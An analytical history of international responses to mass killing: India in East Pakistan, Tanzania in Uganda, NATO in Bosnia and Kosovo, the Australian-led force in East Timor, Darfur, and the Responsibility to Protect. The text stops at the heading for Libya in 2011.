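Until 1971 Pakistan had two halves, separated by about a thousand miles of Indian territory. In December 1970 it held what Ganguly (2014) calls its first free and fair election after decades of military rule. The Awami League, which wanted self-government for the Bengali east, won a majority. General Yahya Khan, the military ruler, refused to hand over power, and on 25 March 1971 he sent the army into action in Dhaka, the eastern capital. Soldiers killed students, Awami League supporters and especially Hindus. Estimates of the death toll by December range from 26,000 (Pakistan's own inquiry) to three million (the Bangladeshi government). Most outside estimates are in the hundreds of thousands.

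The American government knew of the killings almost at once. *In 1971, a Genocide Took Place* (Choudhry, 2013) reports that Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dhaka, cabled details for two weeks of massacres and expulsions that had emptied the city. President Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, continued to support Yahya, who was secretly carrying messages between them and China.

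India could not ignore the killing, because about ten million people fled across its border. From April 1971 it armed and trained Bengali guerrillas. Prott (2022), in *‘We have to tread warily’*, argues that governments turned to covert methods that year because they had no effective system for intervening together. India's army chief also wanted to wait for winter, when the monsoon would be over and snow would block the passes from China. In August India signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union for further protection.

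India wanted more than relief from the burden of hosting refugees. It kept UN staff out of the camps and urged refugees not to go home before a political settlement, which kept up the pressure on Pakistan. Splitting its main enemy in two was also an obvious strategic gain.

Indian troops were already crossing the border when Pakistan bombed Indian airfields on 3 December 1971. India then invaded in strength, and the Pakistani army in the east surrendered on 16 December, almost nine months after the killing began. India claimed self-defence and called the influx of refugees a form of aggression, though its delegate also told the Security Council that India meant to rescue the people of East Bengal. Franck and Rodley, in *After Bangladesh*, saw a conflict between peace and justice, two aims of international law.

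Most governments wanted the fighting to stop. The Soviet Union vetoed calls for a ceasefire in the Security Council, but the General Assembly voted 104 to 11 for a ceasefire and withdrawal, and Nixon sent an aircraft carrier to the Bay of Bengal. Hostility to India soon faded. India withdrew its troops in March 1972, and most governments recognised Bangladesh, although China kept it out of the UN until 1974. More than nine million refugees had returned by late February 1972, according to the Cambridge International Law Journal, which is good evidence that they thought the Pakistani army's killing was over. However, Bengalis took revenge on the Urdu-speaking minority.

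### Tanzania in Uganda

Idi Amin seized power in Uganda in January 1971, and his soldiers and secret police killed between 100,000 and 500,000 people over the next eight years. Exiles and human rights groups reported the murders from early on. African governments still made Amin chairman of the Organisation of African Unity (OAU) in 1975. Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, boycotted that summit and sheltered Milton Obote, the president Amin had overthrown, but he did not invade to stop the killing.

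Nyerere went to war after Ugandan troops occupied a strip of north-western Tanzania in October 1978, killing and looting, and Amin announced that he had annexed it. Tanzanian forces drove them out, crossed the border in January 1979 and took Kampala in April with the help of Ugandan exiles. Libya sent a few thousand troops but failed to save Amin. Nyerere claimed self-defence and said that Ugandans were fighting a separate war to free themselves. Vietnam was making a similar argument about Cambodia that winter. But self-defence is a stronger justification for recovering Tanzanian territory than for marching on Kampala.

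Other governments mostly accepted Tanzania's overthrow of Amin. The OAU tried to mediate, and a few members, including Nigeria and Sudan, criticised Tanzania that summer. Amin had no patron as strong as China, and nobody saw Tanzania as the agent of a hostile bloc. His killings ended when his government fell. Obote returned to office after a disputed election in December 1980, and his army killed a great many civilians in a new civil war.

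### The fall of Srebrenica and the bombing in Bosnia

War began in Bosnia in April 1992, when Bosnian Serb forces set out to drive Muslims and Croats from land they wanted for a Serb state. The war killed about 100,000 people, some 40,000 of them civilians. In August 1992 journalists exposed Serb-run camps where guards starved and murdered prisoners. The Security Council sent peacekeepers to protect aid deliveries but kept an arms embargo that hurt the Bosnian government much more than the well-armed Serbs. In 1993 the Council declared Srebrenica and five other besieged places "safe areas". UN commanders wanted about 34,000 more troops to deter attacks on them, but the Council approved 7,600.

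By July 1995 a few hundred lightly armed Dutch soldiers were guarding Srebrenica. NATO aircraft could help them only if UN officials agreed, and those officials had become wary of air strikes. After NATO bombed an ammunition depot in May, Bosnian Serb troops had seized nearly 400 peacekeepers and chained some of them to sites NATO was likely to bomb.

Ratko Mladić's forces attacked the Srebrenica enclave on 6 July. UN commanders refused or delayed Dutch requests for air support until the afternoon of 11 July, when two aircraft bombed Serb vehicles. The Serbs threatened to kill captured Dutch soldiers and shell the refugees, so the Dutch government asked for the strikes to stop. The town fell that day. About 25,000 people crowded around the Dutch base at nearby Potočari, where Serb soldiers separated the men from their families. On 13 July the Dutch made some 300 men leave the base. Over the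 following days the Serbs shot nearly all of them, along with thousands of others they had caught fleeing through the woods.

The disaster made it impossible to pretend that the peacekeepers were protecting the safe areas. At a conference in London on 21 July, Western governments threatened a major air campaign if the Serbs attacked Goražde, another safe area, and NATO soon extended the threat to the rest. The UN's civilian officials lost their veto over air strikes. British peacekeepers left Goražde in late August, so the Serbs could no longer take them hostage. On 28 August a mortar shell killed 43 people at a market in Sarajevo. NATO began bombing two days later, three years after the reports from the camps.

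In *"A Problem from Hell"*, Samantha Power credits the change partly to pressure on Clinton from Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate. A review published by the Hoover Institution argues instead that the officials involved acted because they thought American leadership of NATO, and perhaps the alliance itself, was in danger. The two explanations overlap more than the review suggests. Clinton had promised about 20,000 American troops to help evacuate the peacekeepers if the UN pulled out. In July Dole got the Senate to vote to lift the arms embargo, and Britain and France had said they would withdraw if it was lifted. Clinton therefore risked having to send Americans into Bosnia to cover a humiliating retreat a year before an election, which made bombing the safer choice.

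NATO relied on a 1993 Security Council resolution that allowed air power in support of the peacekeepers around the safe areas. Russia protested that the bombing went too far, but later contributed troops to the peace force. The fighting ended with a ceasefire in October and the Dayton peace agreement in November.

*How Eliminationist Assaults End* (Goldhagen 2009) argues that credibly threatening the Serbs with serious bombing at the start would have saved tens of thousands of lives. It might have, but when the Serbs gave way in 1995, they were also losing large areas to Croatian and Bosnian government troops. Neither army was strong enough to take that territory in 1992.

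### NATO in Kosovo

Kosovo was a province of Serbia with a mostly Albanian population. Early in 1998 Serbian forces began attacking villages there in a campaign against Albanian separatist guerrillas. By March 1999 the conflict had killed perhaps 2,000 people and driven several hundred thousand from their homes. Western leaders responded faster than they had in Bosnia, because many of them remembered Srebrenica and no longer trusted Slobodan Milošević. They threatened to bomb in October 1998. After Serbia rejected a settlement that would have brought NATO troops into Kosovo, they began bombing on 24 March 1999, about thirteen months after the first massacres.

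By March 1999 NATO had made so many threats over Kosovo that backing down, a month before its fiftieth anniversary summit, would have damaged it. Its members also feared that refugees would destabilise Albania and Macedonia. Russia and China would have vetoed a resolution authorising force, so NATO did not ask for one. Britain claimed a right to use force in an overwhelming humanitarian emergency, while the United States avoided committing itself to a legal theory. On 26 March the Security Council rejected, by twelve votes to three, a Russian draft demanding an end to the bombing. But in 2000 the Group of 77, which speaks for developing countries at the UN, rejected any right of humanitarian intervention.

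Serbian forces killed most of their roughly 10,000 Albanian victims after NATO's bombing started, and expelled some 850,000 people. Serbia had been massing troops beforehand, and its forces carried out the expulsions too systematically to have improvised them all, which counts against critics' claim that NATO provoked the violence. But the decision to bomb led foreign observers to leave, and Clinton had publicly said he did not intend to send ground troops to fight, so NATO had no way to protect people in the first weeks. Milošević withdrew his forces in June, after 78 days of bombing, and most of the Albanian refugees soon went home. Many of Kosovo's Serbs then fled from revenge attacks.

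### Australia and the vote in East Timor

Western governments bombed Serbia without its consent over a province they recognised as Serbian. Six months later, they insisted on Indonesia's consent before entering East Timor even though, as *International Intervention in East Timor* points out, the UN had never recognised Indonesia's claim to the territory.

Indonesia invaded East Timor, a former Portuguese colony, in 1975. In *Profile of Violations*, Silva and Ball estimate for East Timor's truth commission that the conflict caused at least 102,800 deaths between 1974 and 1999, of which 18,600 were killings and the rest were from hunger and disease. For most of that time outside powers helped Indonesia or ignored what it was doing. Australia recognised the annexation. Cook (2010), in *East Timor and the Power of International Commitments*, quotes the memoirs of the American ambassador to the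 UN in 1975, who boasted of keeping the organisation "utterly ineffective" over the invasion.

Australia started the events of 1999 by accident. In December 1998 its prime minister, John Howard, wrote to Indonesia's new president, B.J. Habibie, suggesting autonomy for East Timor and a long delay before any vote on its future. Howard wanted the territory to stay Indonesian, according to *Fire, ash and official secrecy* (Dobell, 2023), a review of Australia's official history. Habibie wrote "Why not independence?" on the letter and announced an immediate vote.

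An agreement of 5 May left security to Indonesia, whose army was arming and directing the militias that terrorised supporters of independence. American officials had known about the army's role for months, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. sought to preserve close ties to Indonesian military* (2019). On 30 August almost every registered voter cast a ballot, and 78.5 per cent chose independence. After the result came out on 4 September, soldiers and militiamen burned much of the territory and forced about 200,000 people, possibly more, into Indonesian West Timor. Over the year they killed at least 1,400 people, and possibly 2,600, according to The Jakarta Post's *Timor Leste atrocities not forgotten* (2014).

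Australians were appalled. Schwartz, who handled peacekeeping at the White House during the crisis, recalls in *The Intervention in East Timor* (2001) that they even supported a tax increase to pay for an intervention. Howard's government would lead a force only if Indonesia consented, the UN authorised it, South-East Asian governments backed it and the United States actively supported it. When Howard telephoned Clinton on 6 September to ask for American troops, Clinton replied that his forces were overstretched, partly because of the Balkans.

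### How Indonesia came to consent

Indonesia's foreign minister told outsiders that they "would have to fight" their way onto the beach. When Habibie met a Security Council delegation on 9 September, he rejected a foreign force, but he accepted one three days later.

In between, the United States and international lenders put pressure on Indonesia to agree. On 9 September Admiral Dennis Blair, the American commander in the Pacific, met General Wiranto, the head of Indonesia's armed forces. The U.S. State Department's *CINCPAC Meeting with General Wiranto* (1999) reproduces the talking points that Blair left with him. In them, the United States warned of lasting damage to Indonesia's foreign relations, but assured Wiranto that it did not want the country to break up and that East Timor was "a special case". Washington suspended military ties and then arms sales. These suspensions mattered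 mainly as a signal, since they held up only about $7 million of undelivered equipment, according to the Arms Control Association.

The financial threats were much larger. Indonesia was recovering from an economic collapse with help from an international rescue package worth more than $40 billion. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) suspended talks on its part of the programme, and the Paris Club of creditor governments put off discussing debt relief. Clinton warned publicly that Indonesia's recovery would be "crashed" if it did not fix the situation, Scoop reported. The Christian Science Monitor's *What made Indonesia accept peacekeepers* reports that $5.9 billion of budget support and up to $8 billion of debt rescheduling were at risk.

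Asia-Pacific leaders were meeting in Auckland that week, so Habibie faced several of these governments at once, including Indonesia's neighbours. The UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Mission to Indonesia* (1999) records that the Council's delegation also thought it had helped by confronting Indonesian officials with evidence that their accounts of events were false.

Some of the pressure that people later credited came too late to have made Habibie give way. *World Bank freezes all new loans to Indonesia* (Thornton 1999) reported the freeze the day after he did so, and the bank officially blamed a banking scandal. The European Union imposed its arms embargo on 16 September. But the bank's president had written to Habibie earlier that month about the conditions for continued financial support. A campaign group later called this letter crucial, though at the time the group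 was asking the bank's president for a similar favour.

The pressure worked partly because Indonesia's leaders were divided, and President Habibie might have held out longer if he had agreed with his generals. One Indonesian economist told The Christian Science Monitor that most of his colleagues thought the threat of sanctions was a bluff, and that Habibie used it against the army. One of Habibie's aides had said beforehand that the president was weak and hoped for international support. Habibie told the Australian ambassador that the army had resisted so strongly that he feared a coup.

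The Security Council unanimously authorised the force on 15 September, and the first troops landed on 20 September, sixteen days after the result. Indonesia cancelled its security treaty with Australia, and Malaysia's prime minister accused the Australians of wanting to make Indonesia look bad. But several South-East Asian countries, including Malaysia, joined the force. By the end of September the militias had stopped operating in Dili, the capital. *East Timor Crisis* (Niksch, 1999) records that most of them retreated to West Timor, where they controlled the refugee camps, and that all Indonesian troops had left East Timor by 31 October.

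Outsiders could have applied this pressure before the vote. Human Rights Watch criticised governments for holding back because they feared for Indonesia's economy and political stability. Schwartz replies that Habibie might have cancelled the vote if governments had demanded foreign troops, and that many Timorese would have accepted the risk of violence for independence. This is a fair defence of going ahead without a foreign force, but it does not explain why lenders never made their loans conditional on disarming the militias.

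### Stakes and opportunities

Goldhagen says India and Vietnam fought for their own reasons, while the rare interventions in Bosnia, Kosovo and East Timor were meant to stop killing. The two groups differ less than he suggests. Clinton bombed in Bosnia largely to protect NATO, and Schwartz doubts that concern for the Timorese alone would have brought in American troops if Australia, a close ally, had not asked for them. In Rwanda, by contrast, no country able to send an army quickly had much to lose by staying out.

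The interveners also chose fights they could expect to win. The three that invaded by land without authorisation each attacked a neighbour, and NATO relied on aircraft. Australia was the exception, because its coalition had 4,300 troops in East Timor at the end of September, while Indonesia had stationed about 20,000 there. The coalition could hardly have gone in without Indonesia's consent.

| Intervention | Stake | Distance | Relative strength | Authorisation |
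|---|---|---|---|---|
| India in East Pakistan, 1971 | Ten million refugees; a chance to split Pakistan | Shared border | Much stronger in the east | None; claimed self-defence |
| Vietnam in Cambodia, 1978–79 | Border raids; a hostile ally of China | Shared border | Much stronger | None; claimed self-defence |
| Tanzania in Uganda, 1979 | Invasion of its territory | Shared border | Similar on paper, but Amin's army was falling apart | None; claimed self-defence |
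| NATO in Bosnia, 1995 | NATO's credibility; trapped peacekeepers | Air bases in Italy | Overwhelming in the air, with local armies on the ground | Security Council |
| NATO in Kosovo, 1999 | NATO's credibility; refugees in neighbouring states | Air bases in Italy | Overwhelming in the air | None; Britain claimed humanitarian necessity |
| Australian-led force in East Timor, 1999 | Public anger; regional stability | About 700 km by sea | Stronger than the militias, weaker than Indonesia | Security Council, with Indonesia's consent |

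## Darfur, 2003–2010

American officials had avoided the word "genocide" over Rwanda, and many campaigners concluded that governments would act if someone publicised the killing and called it genocide. Darfur, in western Sudan, tested this belief. In September 2004 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, said that Sudan's government and its militias had committed genocide there, and a large American movement kept Darfur in the news for years. Other governments sent aid and monitors, started a criminal investigation and eventually agreed on a big peacekeeping force. That force took over only at the start of 2008, by which time most of the victims were dead.

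### The war and the Janjaweed

Darfur had about six million people, most of them Muslims. Non-Arab farmers such as the Fur and Masalit lived alongside Arab herders, and the Zaghawa, also non-Arab, kept herds in the north. From the late 1970s drought pushed herders south onto farmland, and civil war in neighbouring Chad brought in weapons and people looking for land. According to *Darfur and the failure of the responsibility to protect* (de Waal, 2007), the government in Khartoum usually handled local disputes by arming one side, almost always the Arabs.

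In early 2003, two rebel groups, the Sudan Liberation Army (SLA) and the Justice and Equality Movement (JEM), attacked government forces. Their fighters came mainly from the Fur, Masalit and Zaghawa peoples. Both groups wanted a share of power and money, and feared that peace talks between Khartoum and rebels in southern Sudan would divide these without them.

The government in Khartoum responded to the rebellion by using the Janjaweed, militias drawn from some of Darfur's camel-herding Arab tribes and from recent Arab immigrants. They wanted their neighbours' land. According to de Waal, the government let them pursue their own aims with impunity if they put down the rebellion. It reportedly also gave them salaries, arms and identity cards. Many other Darfurian Arabs stayed out of the war at first.

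In a typical attack, aircraft bombed a village, then soldiers in trucks and Janjaweed on horses or camels surrounded it. They shot the men, raped women, and looted and burned the houses. By August 2004 they had completely destroyed more than 405 villages. About 1.2 million people had fled to other parts of Darfur and 200,000 to Chad.

### How many people died

The best estimate of the death toll comes from *Patterns of mortality rates in Darfur conflict* (Degomme and Guha-Sapir, 2010), which combined 63 household surveys from Darfur. The paper calculated excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond those expected in peacetime. The result depends on how many people normally died in Darfur, which nobody knows exactly. African Arguments' *Darfur* (2010) gives the paper's totals under two assumptions, along with the paper's figure for violent deaths.

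| Deaths, September 2003 to end of 2008 | Estimate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| From violence | 62,000 | 32,000–139,000 |
| All excess deaths, assuming low peacetime mortality | 298,000 | 178,000–462,000 |
| All excess deaths, assuming the usual rate for sub-Saharan Africa | 211,000 | 91,000–374,000 |

Violence accounted for between a fifth and a third of the deaths. It was the main cause in 2004, but from 2005 disease killed more people, especially diarrhoea in crowded camps. Many of those people were in the camps because soldiers and militiamen had burned their homes and food, so the government's campaign was responsible for far more deaths than those from violence alone. Outside powers might have prevented the massacres by sending soldiers, and could have prevented many of the later deaths by providing clean water and clinics.

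The surveys have gaps because interviewers could not reach some areas and families with no survivors could not report their dead. The count also starts several months into the war. *Quantifying Genocide* (Reeves 2010) puts the toll at 500,000 from all causes, including deaths in eastern Chad. Reeves was a prominent campaigner on Sudan, and this figure is above Degomme and Guha-Sapir's range.

### Powell's finding of genocide

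For the first year of the Darfur conflict, foreign reporters in Sudan mostly covered the north–south peace talks. Maddox dates the change in coverage to 19 March 2004, when Mukesh Kapila, the UN's humanitarian coordinator in Sudan, compared Darfur with Rwanda. The Nation's *Genocide in Darfur* publicised a petition asking US Secretary of State Colin Powell to call the killings genocide and support immediate intervention. The US Congress declared in July 2004 that genocide was taking place.

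William Taft IV, the State Department's legal adviser, had already told Powell in a secret memo of 25 June that a finding of genocide would have no immediate legal consequences for the United States, as opposed to moral or political ones, but might spur other countries to act. The National Security Archive's *Characterization of Darfur violence as "genocide" had no "legal consequences" for U.S* (2011) reproduces the memo. In 1994, officials had feared that using the word "genocide" would oblige them to act.

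The State Department also sent a team to Chad to question refugees. As U.S. Department of State's *Documenting Atrocities in Darfur* (2004) explains, the interviewers worked at 19 sites in July and August. They picked part of a camp at random, went to every tenth dwelling and chose one adult in each. They spoke to 1,136 people in all:

- 61 per cent had seen attackers kill a member of their family.
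- About four-fifths had seen the complete destruction of their village.
- Half said that soldiers and Janjaweed had attacked together, and another quarter that soldiers had come alone.
- A third had heard racial insults during the attack.
- Of the 400 people asked about rebels, nearly nine in ten said there had been no rebel activity in or near their village beforehand.

The survey was good evidence about the refugees in Chad, but most of them came from villages within 50 miles of the border, and the team did not interview the much larger number of displaced people still in Darfur. The refugees also could not say what leaders in Khartoum intended, and intent is what separates genocide from other crimes. Powell's staff had hoped the survey would settle whether this was genocide, but it did not, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Colin Powell's Decision to Declare Genocide in Darfur*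 (2011).

In *The Crisis in Darfur*, his testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 9 September 2004, Powell inferred intent from the attackers' actions, citing the killings and rapes, the destruction of food supplies and the obstruction of aid. He concluded that genocide had occurred and might still be going on. But he told the senators that "no new action is dictated by this determination", arguing that the United States was already doing everything it could. He asked for a UN investigation and more African monitors. Salih Booker, who ran the campaign group Africa Action, replied in *Powell Declares Darfur Situation ‘Genocide’*: "You don't declare genocide and then fail to act."

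The Security Council set up the commission that Powell had requested. In January 2005 the commission reported that Sudan's government had committed serious crimes, possibly crimes against humanity, but had not pursued a policy of genocide. The commissioners thought that those who planned the attacks mainly wanted to drive people from their homes in order to defeat the rebels, partly because attackers had often killed young men selectively rather than whole populations. Maddox objects that they looked for intent to destroy the groups as a whole, although the Convention also covers intent to destroy part of a group. The report nonetheless weakened the American position. That spring Robert Zoellick, the new deputy secretary of state, declined to repeat the finding of genocide.

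### Monitors, a court case and a force that Sudan refused

The African Union (AU) had brokers and monitors in Darfur before anyone else. The government and rebels signed a ceasefire in N'Djamena, Chad's capital, on 8 April 2004. De Waal notes that the agreement had two versions and no maps, so the monitors could not tell where each side was supposed to be. When Powell testified, the AU had 125 monitors and 305 soldiers to protect them, in an area about four-fifths the size of Texas. The force later grew to about 7,000, but it depended on voluntary payments from Western governments and sometimes could not pay its troops. It could protect only civilians it happened to come across. De Waal thinks it still achieved a good deal in its first year by improvising and exceeding its orders.

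On 30 July 2004 the Security Council gave Sudan's government 30 days to disarm the Janjaweed and threatened further measures if it did not. The Council did not define the Janjaweed or check whether the government complied, and it took no action when the deadline passed. Its arms embargo covered militias and rebels in Darfur but not the government, which was arming the militias.

Powell's finding had more effect on prosecutions. The UN commission recommended sending the case to the International Criminal Court (ICC), a permanent court in The Hague that tries individuals. The Bush administration opposed the ICC and lobbied African governments for a separate court run by the AU and the UN. John Danforth, the American ambassador to the UN, expected this position to collapse because the United States had itself called the crimes genocide, according to documents in the National Security Archive's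 *U.S. Opposition to International Criminal Court in 2004-2005 Held Up Peacekeeping* (2011). On 31 March 2005 the Council referred Darfur to the ICC by eleven votes to none, with the United States, Algeria, Brazil and China abstaining, according to UN News' *Security Council sends Darfur cases to International Criminal Court* (2005).

The ICC issued warrants for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2009 for crimes against humanity and in 2010 for genocide. Bashir expelled foreign aid organisations after the first warrant and remained president until 2019. The court convicted no one over Darfur until October 2025, when it found the Janjaweed commander known as Ali Kushayb guilty.

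From mid-2005, American diplomats focused on replacing the AU force with a UN one, which would have more reliable funding. On 31 August 2006, a year after world leaders had adopted the Responsibility to Protect, the Security Council approved up to 17,300 troops and 3,300 police for Darfur. UN News' *Security Council votes to set up UN peacekeeping force in Darfur* records that China, Russia and Qatar abstained. The resolution allowed peacekeepers to use force to protect civilians, but its text "invites the consent" of Sudan's government. Bashir refused the following week. No government was prepared to fight its way in, so the UN force did not deploy.

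The United States and China then proposed a joint AU–UN force. After eight more months of bargaining, Sudan agreed, and on 31 July 2007 the Council authorised about 26,000 soldiers and police. The attacks continued. In October government forces attacked Muhajiriya, a town where aid agencies were helping about 45,000 displaced people. *Darfur Adrift* (Sudan Research, Analysis, and Advocacy, 2007) quotes Amnesty International's report that a plane supporting the government forces had been painted white like UN aircraft.

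### What else governments wanted from Sudan

The United States, Britain and Norway were sponsoring talks to end Sudan's north–south war, which had lasted 21 years and killed perhaps two million people. Early in 2004 they debated whether to settle Darfur first, but decided to finish the north–south agreement, partly because the Darfur rebels were too disorganised to negotiate and partly because nobody wanted a new war to wreck the deal. This was a reasonable choice, but it gave Khartoum a way to resist pressure. By September it was refusing to resume the talks at senior level, saying it had to deal with Darfur. Khartoum and the southern rebels signed in January 2005. Human Rights Watch (2005) pointed out that the UN peacekeepers sent to oversee the agreement were to deploy in the north and south but not in Darfur.

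The United States also wanted Sudan's help against terrorists. In April 2006 Ron Capps, a retired army officer working for the State Department in Sudan, complained in a cable that Sudan's government had managed to "pit the US government against itself". CIA operators praised Sudan's cooperation while the agency's analysts described murders by the Janjaweed. The Defense Department already had troops in Iraq and Afghanistan and doubted that it should fight in a third Muslim country. Capps wanted American or NATO troops in Darfur. President George W. Bush had suggested a NATO role that February, but the alliance showed no interest.

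China invested heavily in Sudan's oil and sold it weapons, which made China the closest Khartoum had to a patron. The *New York Times* columnist Nicholas Kristof accused China of underwriting a genocide. In 2004 Powell proposed that the Council consider sanctions on Sudan's oil industry, but it never imposed them. However, China abstained on both the ICC referral and the UN force, and it helped arrange the 2006 compromise. China's interests probably protected Khartoum from severe economic pressure, but they do not explain why Western governments would not send their own troops.

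### The Save Darfur movement and its critics

The Save Darfur Coalition, founded in 2004, brought together more than 500 religious, humanitarian and human rights groups. In September 2006 the actor George Clooney addressed the Security Council, and tens of thousands of people demonstrated in blue hats to demand UN troops. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Twenty years of the Responsibility to Protect and the unfulfilled promise* (2025) credits the campaign with helping to bring about the ICC referral, sanctions and the joint force, though only after immense suffering. American sanctions in 2007 also looked like a victory for the movement. The movement also called for a no-flight zone, which aid agencies feared would ground relief flights and endanger their staff, according to Democracy Now!'s *Mahmood Mamdani on Darfur*.

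De Waal, who advised the AU's mediators at peace talks in Abuja, Nigeria, argues that the demand for UN troops damaged those talks. In March 2006 Sudan's vice-president promised to work to admit UN troops once there was a peace agreement. Foreign governments therefore set a deadline for the talks and hurried them to a conclusion. Abdel Wahid al-Nur, one of the two main SLA leaders, refused to sign and asked the Americans for an intervention like those in Bosnia or Kosovo. Sudan's government feared that UN troops would arrest its leaders for the ICC or help to break up the country.

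He also thinks campaigners overestimated what peacekeepers could do. Darfur's militias were too numerous and well armed for anyone, even the government, to disarm by force. He wanted a negotiated system in which armed groups would first keep to agreed areas and then give up heavy weapons in stages. Diplomats spent too little time working this out because they were busy arguing about the troops' numbers and command.

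De Waal makes a good case that the campaign for troops hurt the Abuja talks, though he also blames Khartoum's bad faith and the rebels' incompetence for Abdel Wahid's refusal to sign. But his argument cannot explain the failure to stop the worst killing, in 2003 and 2004, because the United States made a UN force its priority only in 2005.

Mahmood Mamdani, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in *The Politics of Naming* (2007) that Darfur was a civil war over land and power, in which rebels also committed war crimes. He said the movement's campaigners had turned it into a story of evil Arabs and innocent Africans, and asked why they said so little about Congo, where many more people had died and America's allies had armed some of the killers. He thought the word "genocide" suited the War on Terror because it demonised Arabs. He expected military intervention to spread the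 fighting and wanted a power-sharing deal instead, like the one in the south.

David Rubenstein, the coalition's director, answered that the coalition avoided the labels "Arab" and "African" and wanted both peace talks and a protection force. The historian Gérard Prunier called the government's campaign at least ethnic cleansing. The sociologist Martin Shaw pointed out that a genocide can occur during a civil war, as it did in Rwanda.

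Mamdani was right that the war had local causes and that no foreign army could settle disputes over grazing land, but he underestimated how one-sided the early violence was. The UN commission, whose report he praised, found that attacks on villages were out of all proportion to any rebel threat. His explanation of American motives is also doubtful, since the CIA's interest in fighting terrorism gave Washington a reason to keep on good terms with Khartoum.

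### Why the killing fell after 2004

Violent deaths dropped sharply before most of the outside measures took effect. By 2005, disease was killing more people than violence, when the ICC had only just received the case and the joint force would not deploy for another three years. The AU's patrols may have helped in places, though its force was tiny during 2004.

Part of the explanation is probably that the army and Janjaweed had already emptied much of the countryside. In April 2007 Andrew Natsios, Bush's envoy to Sudan, wrote privately that the government was still displacing people on a large scale but apparently no longer killing them when it destroyed their villages. Surveys that covered many displaced people recorded fewer violent deaths and more deaths from disease. Degomme suggests in *Mortality in Darfur* (2011) that the camps may have protected people from attack while exposing them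 to infection.

People disagree about how to describe the later years. Mamdani emphasised how far the violence had fallen. *The Darfur diversion*, Amandla's review of his book on Darfur, gives a total of 1,500 deaths for 2008. African Arguments noted in January 2010 that more Arabs than non-Arabs had died in violence over the previous two years, unlike in 2003 and 2004. Campaigners replied that Khartoum was still bombing civilians and that millions of people could not safely go home. Both descriptions are accurate, but the war was by then different from the one that a force designed to stop the massacres of 2004 would have been prepared for.

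There is much better evidence that outsiders saved lives through aid. Until late May 2004, relief agencies could hardly work outside Darfur's main towns. Powell and the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, visited Sudan at the end of June, and the government lifted travel restrictions. In July the World Food Programme fed about 940,000 people. Publicity helped get food and medicine into Darfur, although it did not lead other countries to send an army.

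Deaths from diarrhoea rose again between July 2006 and September 2007. The number of aid workers had fallen by 18 per cent while the number of people needing help grew from 3.5 to 4.2 million. Insecurity kept many aid workers away, and Degomme thinks this insecurity may have been the main cause of the rise in deaths. Money was also short, and the World Food Programme had halved its rations in the spring of 2006. During these months, diplomats spent much of their effort on a UN force that never arrived.

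Nobody disarmed the Janjaweed. In 2013 Bashir made them part of a new paramilitary organisation, the Rapid Support Forces, which returned to mass killing in Darfur in 2023.

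## The Responsibility to Protect, 2001–2026

In September 2005, in the third year of the war in Darfur, the world's governments unanimously accepted a Responsibility to Protect (R2P) people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. An international commission had proposed the idea in 2001, and governments weakened it considerably before agreeing to it. The Security Council has since authorised force to protect civilians from their own functioning government only once, in Libya in 2011. Most governments still say they support R2P, though the United States now rejects it.

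### What the commission proposed and what governments accepted

After NATO bombed Serbia over Kosovo without the Security Council's approval, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked critics of intervention how they would respond to another Rwanda or Srebrenica. In 2000 Canada set up the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty to look for an answer. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, and Mohamed Sahnoun, an Algerian diplomat, led the twelve-member commission, which published *The Responsibility to Protect* in December 2001.

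The commissioners wanted to end the argument over whether outsiders had a right to intervene. They reasoned that a state's sovereignty includes a duty to protect its people, and that if the state is unwilling or unable to protect them, the duty passes to other states. Those states should try to prevent the harm, react if it happens and help to rebuild afterwards. The commissioners also set conditions for using force, adapted from just war theory.

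Governments endorsed the responsibility to protect in paragraphs 138 and 139 of the World Summit Outcome, the declaration their leaders adopted at the UN in 2005.

| Question | Commission, 2001 | World Summit Outcome, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms count? | Large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing, actual or feared, including deaths from state neglect, state collapse or natural disaster | Genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity |
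| When do other states step in? | When the state is unwilling or unable to protect people | When peaceful means are inadequate and the authorities "are manifestly failing" |
| What must they do? | Prevent, react and rebuild | Use peaceful means; be "prepared" to take stronger action, case by case |
| What conditions apply to force? | Just cause, right intention, last resort, proportional means and reasonable prospects of success | None beyond the trigger above and the UN Charter |
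| Who can authorise force? | The Security Council first; if it fails to act, the General Assembly can back action, or a regional organisation can act and seek approval afterwards | The Security Council |
| What about the veto? | Permanent members should not block a majority unless their vital interests are at stake | Not mentioned |
| What happens afterwards? | Interveners help to rebuild | No specific duty to rebuild |

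Paragraph 138 mainly covers each state's duty to protect its own population. This duty includes preventing the four crimes and incitement to them. Governments wrote that they "accept that responsibility and will act in accordance with it". Other states should encourage and help them to meet it, and support a UN early warning system.

Paragraph 139 covers what happens when a state fails to protect its people. Its first sentence gives the international community a responsibility to use diplomatic, humanitarian and other peaceful means. The next sentence, which covers sanctions and force, says only that governments are "prepared to take collective action" through the Security Council. The difference was deliberate. John Bolton, the American ambassador to the UN, had told other delegations that August that the United States would not accept a legal obligation to intervene. Early drafts also asked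 the permanent members not to use the veto in these cases, but negotiators removed that request.

The United States opposed the conditions for using force because they might restrict its own decisions, while many developing countries feared that a list of conditions would make intervention look respectable. With no list, the Council could authorise a war without saying how it should be fought or when it should end.

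Narrowing R2P to four crimes had a practical effect within three years. In May 2008 a cyclone killed well over 100,000 people in Myanmar, and the military government obstructed foreign aid. The French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, suggested using R2P to deliver the aid anyway. Other governments objected that R2P did not cover natural disasters, though the commission's version would have covered them.

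### The three pillars

Annan's successor, Ban Ki-moon, set out how the UN should put the two paragraphs into practice in a report in January 2009. He divided them into three pillars, which Jarvis (2025), in *Failure through Consensus Building*, summarises:

- Pillar I: each state protects its own population from the four crimes.
- Pillar II: other states encourage and help it to do so.
- Pillar III: if the state manifestly fails, other states take collective action under the UN Charter.

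Pillar III includes mediation, sanctions and prosecutions as well as force. Ban insisted that the pillars were equally important and that governments did not have to exhaust one before turning to the next. But governments find it much easier to agree on the first two, because neither requires anyone to act against an unwilling government.

### Libya, 2011

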